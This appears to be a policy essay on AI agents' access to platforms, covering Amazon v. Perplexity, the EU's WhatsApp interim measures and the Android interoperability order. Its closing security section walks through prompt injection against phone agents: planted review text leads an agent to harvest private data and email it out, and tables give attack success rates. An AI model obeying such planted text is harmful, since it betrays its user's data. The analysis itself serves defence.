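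The judges also read the CFAA narrowly because it is a criminal statute, and courts resolve ambiguities in such laws in favour of the accused, a principle called the rule of lenity. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, the customers who sent the Assistant there might have been guilty of helping.

*Power Ventures* did not prevent this result, because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court in 2016 had focused on authorization without examining who did the accessing. The judges in the new case examined that question and concluded that Perplexity had not accessed anything, so they did not need to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the site has refused.

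The appeals court also found that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, including the claim that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product.

### What Amazon can still do

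The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their ruling came at a preliminary stage and covers only access under the two hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result could change if a company exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advises agent makers to avoid such direct connections.

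An agent that runs its browser in the provider's data centre could therefore be unlawful even if one that runs it on the user's laptop is lawful, and the user might notice no difference. This gives providers a legal reason to run agents on users' devices, where the agents may also be able to reach users' email and files.

Amazon may also be able to rely on contract law, since the judges said in a footnote that it could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In the *hiQ* case, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, even though hiQ had earlier won on the hacking law. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon might also sue Perplexity for interfering with its property or its contracts, or for getting round technical protections.

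In Amazon's case, however, the contract is with its customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks what happens to those customers if Perplexity is not responsible. Sites could put up so many contractual barriers that people would risk legal trouble by visiting a page without first checking its terms. But Goldman accepts that site owners need some legal way to keep out hostile visitors, and he doubts there is an easy answer.

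Amazon also remains free to detect and block agents. The ruling removed one ground for suing Perplexity when a block fails, but it did not require Amazon to let the Assistant in.

### Security, privacy and advertising

Amazon says security is a main reason it wants agents to identify themselves. Kaba cites "CometJacking", a one-click attack that hijacked Comet's assistant to steal data. He also cites tests in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent site and asked the user for bank login details. PPC Land reports an analysis that found Comet up to 85% more vulnerable to phishing and web attacks than Chrome. When Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, it called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

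The judges found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. The attacks were real, but the phishing test, for example, put the user's bank account at risk, and banning the agent from Amazon would not have prevented that. Amazon's argument is stronger for its own customers' accounts, which hold addresses and saved cards that a hijacked agent could use.

On privacy, Kaba objects that Perplexity's terms allow it to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, answered this in a court brief that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) explains that the customer's Amazon password stays on the customer's device and that Comet handles logins as Chrome and Firefox do. Both accounts can be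 true, because a company's terms may permit more than its product does. The brief also acknowledges that Perplexity's servers can receive information about the page the user asks the Assistant to work on. If that page lists past purchases, Perplexity may learn about them.

Amazon also says that the Assistant makes shopping worse, for instance because it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery that is already on its way. Perplexity replies that the suit is an attempt to suppress a rival that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In its appeal, Perplexity said that Amazon wanted to "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

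Amazon's advertising business earned $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Lin and colleagues expected platforms to defend this kind of income against agents. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which the EFF says covers only products sold on Amazon and can't compare prices with other shops. The brief cites an estimate that airlines' success in undermining fare comparison sites cost American travellers $7.3 billion a year. That estimate is only for airlines, so it is weak evidence of how much shoppers would save with agents, but it illustrates why a large seller might prefer customers not to compare prices.

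None of this proves that Amazon's security concerns are a pretext. Amazon could be worried about both hijacked accounts and lost advertising, and blocking agents addresses both. Its motives would be easier to judge if it published criteria for admitting agents and applied them to its own agents.

Civil liberties groups were more concerned about other people who use software to visit websites than about Perplexity. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University joined, argues that Amazon's reading of the law would expose journalists and researchers to criminal penalties for using automated tools. The EFF gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which used a program posing as an Amazon shopper and found that the site's algorithm hid the best deals from many customers. The EFF adds that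 websites could also use such a law against password managers and screen readers for blind people.

The outcome also matters for detecting steering by agents, because audits of agents' choices rely on automated requests too. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the decision as "a win for user control" and for independent research. But researchers are still exposed to claims that they broke a site's terms, as hiQ was.

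### After the ruling

On 18 August 2026, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the lower court.

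Eleven days later, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of wrongly describing to the Ninth Circuit what its own servers do. The ruling relied heavily on that description, so Amazon could reopen the question of access if it proves the description was wrong.

Amazon had also blocked Meta's AI, Muse, from its store. By then, Meta was in a similar dispute in Europe over its refusal to admit other companies' assistants.

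### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, for example to answer customers' questions. Several AI companies used it to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp, where people could message ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot as they would message a shop. The assistant's provider connects in its own name and doesn't enter anyone's account, so the question of who is acting doesn't arise as it did with Comet.

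On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. Businesses whose main product was something else could still use AI to support their customers. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. After that, only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained. Meta said publicly that chatbots strained a system it had not designed for them, and that people could reach other assistants through app stores and search engines.

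Italy's competition authority acted first, in November 2025, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December. Brazil's authority suspended the ban there in January 2026, with fines of 250,000 reais a day, according to PPC Land (2026). In February the Commission warned Meta that it might order a temporary remedy. Meta lifted the ban on 4 March but began charging general-purpose assistants for access.

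The Commission concluded in April that the fee had the same effect as the ban. To illustrate, at a hypothetical fee of 5 cents per answer, an assistant's provider would owe Meta €60 a year for a user who received 100 answers a month, even if that user paid the provider nothing. Meta AI would owe no such fee to an outside company.

On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order applies throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) until the Commission makes a final decision. Meta risks daily penalties and a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover if it disobeys.

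Such orders, called interim measures, require an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission's findings, in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta* (2026), were all "at first sight", a lower standard of proof than a final decision needs:

- Meta has dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023.
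- It abused that position by refusing access to an interface that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them.
- The harm was urgent because the market for assistants is at a stage when small companies can still challenge large ones.

The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. It chose competition law although Meta is a gatekeeper under the DMA. The law firm Steptoe explains that none of the DMA's duties covered the case. Article 7 requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, but it does not require Meta to admit AI assistants to its interface for businesses.

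Meta said it would challenge the order in the EU's General Court. Soon after the five days passed, Steptoe wrote that there was still no public confirmation that Meta had restored access.

### When a refusal of access is an abuse

EU competition law usually lets even a dominant firm choose its business partners. In the leading case, *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, meaning that no realistic substitute exists. The publisher failed because it could sell papers in shops or by post. An assistant maker would fail for the same reason if its users could download an app.

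The Court made an exception in its *Android Auto* judgment of 25 February 2025. Android Auto is Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, had an app for finding and booking electric-car charging points, and in 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the resources needed to create a template, the standard layout that lets a type of app run safely on the car's screen. The Italian authority fined Google more than €102 million in 2021. An Italian court hearing Google's appeal then asked the Court of Justice how the law applied.

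The Court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant firm developed the platform intending to let other companies use it. In that case, refusing access can be an abuse even if access would only make the rival's app more attractive to consumers. The authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition. Enel X and its competitors stayed in the market and even grew, but this did not rule out potential harm.

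A dominant firm can still justify a refusal by proving that access would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use, or that access is impossible for other technical reasons. The absence of a template is not a justification in itself. If no exception applies, the firm must develop what is needed within a reasonable time, and it may ask for appropriate payment that takes account of the actual cost of the work.

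Agents' access to platforms depends on how strictly courts apply the security exception. A charging app shows a map and a few buttons, so one well-designed template can make it safe. An agent that operates other apps can do much more, and its provider can't guarantee that a malicious web page will never mislead it. If any remaining risk justified refusal, a platform could refuse nearly every agent. If the platform instead had to show that no safeguard would reduce the risk to a reasonable level, it would have to offer limited access before refusing altogether. The judgment does not settle where between these two standards the threshold lies.

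### WhatsApp and Amazon under this test

The WhatsApp case fits the *Android Auto* exception well, because Meta built the interface for other companies and had admitted assistants before it excluded them. Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable for rival assistants and whether its withdrawal eliminates effective competition. That test seems too demanding after *Android Auto*, although Meta could defend it by arguing that it opened the interface for customer service and never meant it for distributing other firms' assistants. The Commission could reply that Meta's terms contained no such limit until October 2025.

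Meta's technical defence also has weaknesses. If chatbots overload the system, Meta could cap their traffic or charge for the capacity they use, and the judgment allows an appropriate price. The June order is stricter because it requires free access, but it is meant to preserve the earlier situation while the Commission investigates. A final decision could allow a fee that reflects Meta's costs.

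Urgency is the weaker point in the Commission's case. Meta AI had hardly any of the chatbot market in January 2026 despite being in WhatsApp, and it is not obvious that a few years without WhatsApp would do irreparable harm to ChatGPT. The case for urgency is stronger for small assistants such as Spain's Luzia, which may lack a famous app of their own. Meta also has a precedent in its favor. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but the EU courts suspended them within months because the judges had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the measures.

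The same law would be harder to apply to Amazon. Perplexity would first have to show that Amazon is dominant. It could then argue that Amazon built its marketplace for outsiders, but those outsiders are sellers and shoppers, and Amazon has never invited independent agents to log in to customers' accounts. If a court treated agents as a new group seeking access, *Bronner* would apply, and Perplexity would struggle to show that access is indispensable, because shoppers can use Amazon's website themselves. If the court instead treated the agent as the shopper's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did, Amazon would be refusing customers it had already admitted.

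### The American and European routes compared

| | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | WhatsApp interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Hacking statutes | Article 102 TFEU |
| Who went to law | The platform, to keep an agent out | The authority, to get assistants in |
| Effect | Amazon cannot use these statutes against Comet, on the present evidence | Meta must admit rival assistants free of charge |
| Technical blocking | Still allowed | Not allowed, as far as the order reaches |
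| Who benefits | Makers of agents that run on the user's device | General-purpose assistants in the European Economic Area |
| How long it lasts | Until new evidence or a final judgment changes it | Until the Commission's final decision, unless a court intervenes |

American antitrust law probably would not provide the missing right of access, because courts rarely require a firm to deal with its rivals. The best-known exception, the Supreme Court's 1985 *Aspen Skiing* decision, concerned a company that stopped selling a joint ski pass after offering it with a smaller competitor for years. In both systems, therefore, a firm takes a greater legal risk by withdrawing access than by never granting it.

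Meta is in legal trouble partly because it once let other companies' assistants in, so other platform owners who have watched the case may decide to admit none. Article 6(7) of the DMA avoids this problem for designated operating systems, because a gatekeeper's duty there depends on which features its own services use, not on whether it gave others access before. No such rule covers shops and messaging apps.

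The European order also helps only assistants that people message. It lets ChatGPT answer questions inside WhatsApp, but it doesn't let an agent read a user's chats or send messages from the user's account. Comet has that kind of access to Amazon, but no right to keep it. If Amazon finds a reliable way to detect the Assistant, Perplexity can redesign its browser again or accept Amazon's terms. Large companies with something to offer in return should be better able to negotiate those terms than small ones, although Amazon blocked Meta.

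## The EU order opening Android to rival assistants

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to offer other companies, free of charge, effective interoperability with "the same hardware and software features" of its operating system that its own products can use. So if Google lets Gemini control other apps, it must let ChatGPT control them too, but it doesn't have to offer rivals a feature that its own products can't use.

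Android has been subject to this duty since 7 March 2024, but Google had not explained how it would apply the duty to AI features, according to *All for One, and One for None*, a commentary on legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog. The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted a binding order on 16 July.

### What Gemini can do on Android that rivals cannot

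In *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission argues that Android is a key channel for any AI service, because about 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, and that assistants are becoming a main way of using a phone. It says Google gives Gemini deep access to Android but withholds many of the same features from assistants that users install themselves, so Gemini could win even against a better assistant.

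According to Scott Morton, Google has reserved several Android features for its own services. Holding down the home button opens Gemini or Circle to Search, Google's tool for searching whatever is on the screen, and passes them the screen's contents. "Hey Google" works at any time because a dedicated low-power chip listens for the phrase, and outside companies cannot use that chip. AppSearch, a store on the phone where apps put data for an assistant to search, is open only to the default assistant. A user could in principle make a rival the default, but only by replacing Gemini. Google also reserves the tools for acting inside other apps.

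The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, disputes that rivals are shut out. Its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) cite Perplexity, which persuaded Samsung to pre-install its assistant with its own wake phrase. This shows that a phone maker can provide a way around Google's restrictions, but it doesn't help a company without such a deal or a Samsung owner who would rather use another assistant.

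The order is also a precaution. The Commission did not find that Gemini already dominated the market for assistants, and ChatGPT became the most popular one without any of the reserved features. ChatGPT's success shows that people will open an app to ask a question, but it gives little indication of whether they would use an assistant that has to stop and return control to them whenever a task involves another app.

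### The 11 features

The order covers 11 features in four groups:

| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over the current app and receive what is on the screen |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own name, even when the screen is off |
| Context | Central access to apps' data on the phone | Search in one place the data that apps have agreed to share |
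| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as a booking number during a call |
| Context | Ambient data | Follow the live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that an app has defined, such as sending a message |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would, in a separate virtual window |
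| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the same terms as Google's |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else |

Google may reserve five of them, including screen automation, for certified assistants. Users must consent before any assistant they install gets access.

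The first two action features are Android's versions of the two ways an agent can use other software, through an interface or through the screen. Structured integration works only if an app's developer has chosen to define tasks for assistants, such as "create a note" or "schedule a meeting". Google must offer tasks in eight of its own apps: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Screen automation runs in a window the user doesn't see and works even if the developer has defined no tasks.

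Models that run on the phone respond faster than models in a data centre, work offline and can keep personal data on the device. Android already lets outside developers call Gemini Nano, and the order guarantees them the same performance Google's own services get.

### Ordering dinner through all four groups

Suppose a woman is driving home with a rival's assistant on her phone and her route on the screen. She says the assistant's name and then, "Order the usual for eight o'clock."

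1. **Invocation.** The low-power chip runs a small sound model that listens for the name. When it detects something similar, a second check confirms it and the assistant starts.
2. **Context.** The assistant has to find out what "the usual" is. It searches the store on the phone for past orders, if the delivery app has put them there, and finds her home address.
3. **Actions.** If the delivery app has defined a task for placing an order, the assistant calls it. If not, it opens the app in a virtual window, selects the dish, enters the address and asks her to confirm the total.
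4. **Resources.** A model on the phone turns her speech into text even where the signal is poor. Background execution keeps Android from suspending the assistant while the navigation app fills the screen.

Without invocation, she would have to pull over and open an app, even though "Hey Google" would have worked. Without context, she would have to dictate the restaurant, dish and address. Without the action features, the assistant could only tell her which restaurant to order from, and without resources, it might stop halfway through the order. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) therefore argues that a gap at any one stage would make fair competition with Gemini unrealistic.

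That is most convincing for actions, because an assistant that can't act in other apps can't complete the order. It is least convincing for resources. An assistant can run its models in the cloud and lose only some speed and privacy, though it would still need permission to work in the background. Scott Morton herself thinks on-device processing may be the hardest part to regulate, because it depends on each manufacturer's strategy. An assistant designed to run on the phone will work badly on a cheap device, whatever access Google allows.

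The order binds only Google. The Commission expects app developers to gain customers from assistants, but a delivery app that fears the "DoorDash problem" may disagree. It can decline to define any tasks, or it can try to block automated use, as Amazon did with Comet.

### Duties that apply to every feature

Four general duties are meant to stop Google from granting access that is useless in practice:

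- **No charge.** Access is free on all Android devices, including those that other companies make.
- **Equal effectiveness.** What rivals get must work as well as what Google's own services get, without more cumbersome settings or extra steps for the user.
- **No default requirement.** Google may not make access depend on the assistant being the phone's default.
- **New functions at the same time.** When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it as soon as Google's own services do.

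Google must also document how everything works, let developers test it before release and give them reasonable technical help. It can't pass this work on to phone makers. The wake-word requirement applies only to phones that already have the necessary chip.

The second duty responds to platforms' past conduct. Scott Morton recalls that platforms have used burdensome permissions and warnings to defeat users' choices, and cites litigation over how Google handled alternative app stores on Android. If a rival's users have to get through five screens of warnings and Gemini's users only one, many of the rival's users will give up, even though both assistants formally have the same access.

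The order still lets phone makers pre-install an assistant, make it the default and take money for the position. Under the third duty, other assistants keep their access in that case, but most people don't change their defaults. *All for One, and One for None* also found little in the April draft to ensure that users learn they have a choice, so rivals will mostly have to tell them.

Google has to implement the order in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, but it has until Android 19, and 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. During that extra year, Google may be able to make users pick one assistant to call by voice, which would delay the side-by-side use Scott Morton hoped for. Even after 2028, only a few assistants may be able to listen at once, because the chip has limited memory and the April draft let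 the chip's capabilities limit how many wake words run together, without setting a minimum.

### What changed between April and July

The April draft had 13 features. *Keeping the Gate* counts 12 in the final order, while the Commission counts 11. The difference seems to come from access to Google's own apps, which the draft listed separately and the Commission now lists under structured integration.

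The final order drops "proactive suggestions", such as the flight number that Google's Magic Cue can bring up when the user's partner asks about the flight in a message. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* had proposed letting any outside app contribute to and display these suggestions. Rivals can still build their own version with the context-aware features, and have apparently lost only the right to take part in Google's. The Commission's final list also leaves out Google Photos, which the draft would have opened.

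Most of the deadlines, originally 1 January 2027, moved back by seven months. Scott Morton fears the market could tip very soon, so the delay may matter as much as any change in scope.

A less visible change is that the final text more often requires a result, where the draft often required a programming interface. For wake words, the draft required Google to create an interface, or open an existing one, through which developers could register their sound models. The final text requires only that developers have "the ability to enrol a sound model". For on-device models, the draft required Google to provide the same privileged interfaces that its own system service uses, or equivalent ones. The final text requires access to the same functions, except those available only to internal components of the operating system. Google still has a general duty to provide well-documented interfaces where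 relevant.

*Keeping the Gate* considers this a step back for enforcement. An interface is fixed and outsiders can find it, so a developer can call it, compare its behaviour with the documentation, and complain to the Commission if the two differ. But Google can deliver a result in several ways, some much less open or stable than others, so the Commission has to test whether a rival gets what Gemini gets. It might have to give both assistants the same spoken command several hundred times on the same phone and compare how often each one activated, how long it took and whether it completed the task.

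When several AI models compete for the same chip, those with lower priority slow down disproportionately. Even if a tester finds a clear gap, they cannot easily tell whether Google's priorities or the hardware caused it. The Commission's 2025 order on connected devices gave Apple explicit speed and delay figures for one type of Wi-Fi connection, but the April draft for Android had no comparable figures for wake words.

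However, there is a good reason to prefer rules about results, because assistants change quickly. Such a rule still applies if Google moves Gemini to a new interface, unlike a rule that names the old one. The Commission gives a similar answer on whether Google could escape the order by changing its features. The exception for internal components is the weaker point, because Google could build more of Gemini's abilities into the operating system and then argue that some of them were now internal.

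### The economic case for the order

Writing about the draft, Scott Morton argues that preventing a monopoly is much cheaper than breaking one up. Her example is the American search case that Google lost in 2024. Google paid Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches on Apple's devices and required makers of certified Android phones to pre-install Google Search and put it on the home screen. Rivals then got too few searches to improve their products. She sees the reserved features as the same strategy applied to AI, because an assistant that people can't easily use learns less from them and falls further behind.

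The argument depends on how much assistants learn from their users, which economists dispute. But an unnecessary order would do less harm than a late one, because it would impose some needless engineering on Google, whereas a late order might be unable to reverse the market's tipping.

She also expects the order to encourage investment in Europe, where AI start-ups receive 6% of global funding, compared with 61% in the United States and 17% in China. Equal access to Android users gives a start-up a larger potential market, which raises the expected return on founding one. This effect is plausible but probably smaller than she suggests. The order opens European phones to companies from anywhere, so it does not necessarily make Europe a better place to build an assistant.

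The order also does not cover the iPhone. Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its new AI models on Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate the deal, because Google's technology could power the favoured assistant on both Android phones and iPhones. She concedes that outsiders know too little about the deal's terms to judge its effect on competition.

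### Is Google the wrong target?

ICLE objected to the draft on the grounds that Google is a challenger in this market. ChatGPT had roughly 70% of chatbot use in Europe in April 2026, and integration with Android is one of the few advantages Google has over it. If Google must share that advantage, OpenAI and other large companies are best placed to benefit, and competition between assistants could weaken. ICLE also doubts the Commission's view that phones are the gateway. In October 2025, Gemini had about 813 million monthly sessions on desktop and 369 million on mobile.

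The figures for desktop use are weak evidence of how people would use rival agents on phones if they could. People now use assistants mostly for research, drafting and coding, which are easier on a large screen. Ordering dinner by voice is better suited to a phone, but rivals can't yet offer it there in the way Gemini can.

The point about OpenAI is stronger. Gemini keeps its access under the order, but ChatGPT, the market leader, gains access that only its main competitor had. That could strengthen ChatGPT's influence over what people choose, but without the order Google could gain the same influence through the phones it already controls. The order also gives smaller assistants features they could never have negotiated for.

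### Free-riding and the incentive to invest

ITIF argues that rivals will benefit from Google's work without paying for it. If Google builds screen automation, for example, every competitor can use it the day it is released, and Google cannot charge even a reasonable fee to recover the cost. ITIF calls this public-utility regulation and predicts that Google and others will invest less in Android. It adds that "effective" interoperability should mean only as much access as an equally efficient rival needs to compete, whereas the Commission wants to make rivals as effective as Google.

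Part of this is a complaint about the law itself. Article 6(7) requires "free of charge" access to the "same" features, so the Commission could hardly have allowed a fee. On the same day, the Commission adopted a second order, under Article 6(11), that requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web, from January 2027. That article does allow a price. In the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data, the price is Google's extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return on capital.

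Whether free access discourages investment depends on how Google earns its return. Suppose a new feature costs €100 million to develop. It earns Google €60 million by making Android phones more attractive than iPhones, and another €70 million because anyone who wants it has to use Gemini. With exclusive use, Google makes €30 million in profit. If it has to share the feature, it keeps the €60 million and breaks even if Gemini still earns €40 million of the €70 million in open competition. If Gemini earns less than that, Google loses money and should not build the feature. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real ones. Both sides can be right about different features, and ITIF's objection is strongest for those that do little to sell phones.

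The order applies only in the EU, though, and Google develops Android for the whole world. It can keep a feature exclusive to Gemini in the United States and earn most of its return there. The greater risk is therefore that Google will withhold new features from Europe. Article 6(7) allows this because Google must give rivals access only to features that its own products have there.

In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI would not come to European iPhones with the next version of iOS, and it blamed the DMA. ICLE expected Google might respond in the same way, by withdrawing or weakening Gemini's advanced functions, which would leave Europeans with equal access to fewer or weaker functions.

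Scott Morton replies that holding back hurts a company that has a competitor. If Android phones offer several good assistants and iPhones don't, Apple may lose customers in Europe. Google would face the same pressure if Apple decided to comply. Google would also find it harder than Apple to withhold what it already offers, because millions of Europeans can already say "Hey Google" to their phones, whereas Apple withheld a product they had never had. Google could withhold new functions more easily, since few people would miss something they had never used.

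## Security risks of giving agents deep access

Phone makers have spent years limiting what each app can see and do. Any assistant that orders dinner inside a delivery app needs exemptions from several of those limits. Gemini's access to Android is unusual for an app, and the July order extends that access to assistants from other companies.

### How a phone contains a bad app

Android and iOS run every app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' files or pressing their buttons. A malicious torch app, for example, can't get into the user's banking app. Apps need the user's permission to use things outside the sandbox, such as the microphone or contacts. Google and Apple also review apps before listing them in their stores, and can remove them later.

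Other rules protect what the user sees. Criminals use overlays, windows that one app draws on top of another, to put a fake login box over a real banking app. Apple (2026) explains in its response to the Commission's consultation on the draft order that iOS doesn't let apps draw over each other. Android generally requires the user's permission for overlays, and by default it blocks taps that pass through an untrusted one.

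An agent that reads the screen and works in other apps cuts across most of these protections:

| Protection | What it normally does | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Stops apps from reading or operating each other | The agent reads and operates several apps |
| Permissions | Limit each app to what the user has granted it | The agent can use other apps that have permissions of their own |
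| App review | Checks an app before people install it | Hostile text can reach the agent later, through an app that passed the review |
| The user's attention | Lets the owner notice odd behaviour on the screen | The agent can work in a window that the owner doesn't see |

The change to app review may matter most. An ordinary attacker has to get a malicious program onto the phone, but someone who wants to misuse an agent only has to get it to read their text. They could post a fake product review in a shopping app without having software on the phone or asking for any permissions, and every app involved may be working as its developer intended.

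Android's app sandbox still helps protect agents from hidden instructions. On the web, an attacker can sometimes hide instructions in a page's code. *MobileProbe* (2026) notes that Android's separation between apps makes this largely infeasible for outsiders, so they have to put instructions in ordinary content such as reviews, messages and posts.

### Why prompt injection is hard to stop

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any content it reads during the task as one stream. Developers mark the parts and train the model to give priority to the user, but nothing in the model strictly enforces this. Prompt injection exploits this gap by planting text that the agent mistakes for part of its task. *Not an A11y* (2026) explains that phone agents are particularly exposed because they read the screen again before each action, and any of those readings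 can contain planted text.

Database programmers once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. They solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent, because they have to interpret everything they read. *Not an A11y* recommends treating all text on the screen as untrusted data unless the user has authorised it. This is the right principle, but the model itself usually has to apply it and can make mistakes. A shopping agent also has to follow some of the text on a page, such as "minimum order €30" or "choose a delivery slot before paying".

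Filtering out suspicious content doesn't solve the problem either, because planted text can look normal. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how realistic planted text looked and how often it worked.

Training can make a model much harder to fool, but it cannot guarantee that the model will resist wording nobody has tried yet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Apple quotes, wrote in December 2025 that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated". OpenAI admitted something similar that month. Restricting what an agent can do after someone has fooled it is the more dependable defence, but it also limits what the agent can do for its user.

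### Planted text on a grocery page

Suppose a man asks an assistant made by a gatekeeper's rival to buy everything on his shopping list while he watches a film on the same phone. As the European Commission describes the normal process, the assistant opens the list in a window he can't see, reads it, then opens the supermarket's app and orders each item. Now suppose the page for pasta has a review addressed to shopping agents. When the assistant takes a screenshot to find the button that adds the pasta to the basket, the screenshot includes the review.

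A well-trained model will probably ignore it. If the model follows it, the damage depends on what the assistant can reach.

An agent with access only to a supermarket's app might buy the wrong product or too much of it. The user has a fair chance of catching this if the agent shows the basket and the total before paying.

With access to the screen, the agent may also see what appears during the film, such as a private message or a login code. If it can search data stored by apps on the phone, it may find his past orders, notes and bookings. The agent needs the past orders for a shopping task, but text on the pasta page could also make it search for data unrelated to food.

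So far, whoever wrote the review has learned nothing, because the information is still on the phone or with the assistant's maker. If the agent can act in other apps, it could email that person what it found. The man would still see a correct grocery order to approve, because the email is in a different app.

The serious risk comes from combining strangers' text, private data and a way to send that data out. If a phone blocked the assistant from opening email during a grocery order, the model would be just as easy to fool, but the worst outcome would be a bad order. The block would also stop the assistant from emailing the user's flatmate to ask whether they need milk, which the user might want it to do.

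### How often the attacks succeed

AI developers publish some attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rates varied widely by setting, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, as a phone agent does, with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

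If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded within 200 tries. The observed rate was lower, which suggests that some targets were much harder than others. The rate after many attempts matters because anyone can use a public assistant, so an attacker can test different wordings on their own copy before posting one where other people's agents will read it.

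Anthropic's later model, Claude Opus 5, did far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model used a browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety.

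Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (3 divided by 129). They are not a random sample, since attackers look for whatever the tests missed. The Decoder also notes that the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software. Another company that builds an agent on the same model may not have the same safeguards.

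Independent tests on phones have found much higher rates of successful attacks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, gave six agents 142 ordinary tasks in 13 real Android apps and planted instructions in emails, web pages, social posts, files or the output of connected tools. They checked the state of the phone afterwards, for example whether the agent had sent an email to the attacker. They counted partly completed attacks as successful and excluded tasks in which the agent failed before it reached the planted text.

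| Agent | Tasks in which it reached the text | Followed it | Resisted it and finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 124 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 106 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

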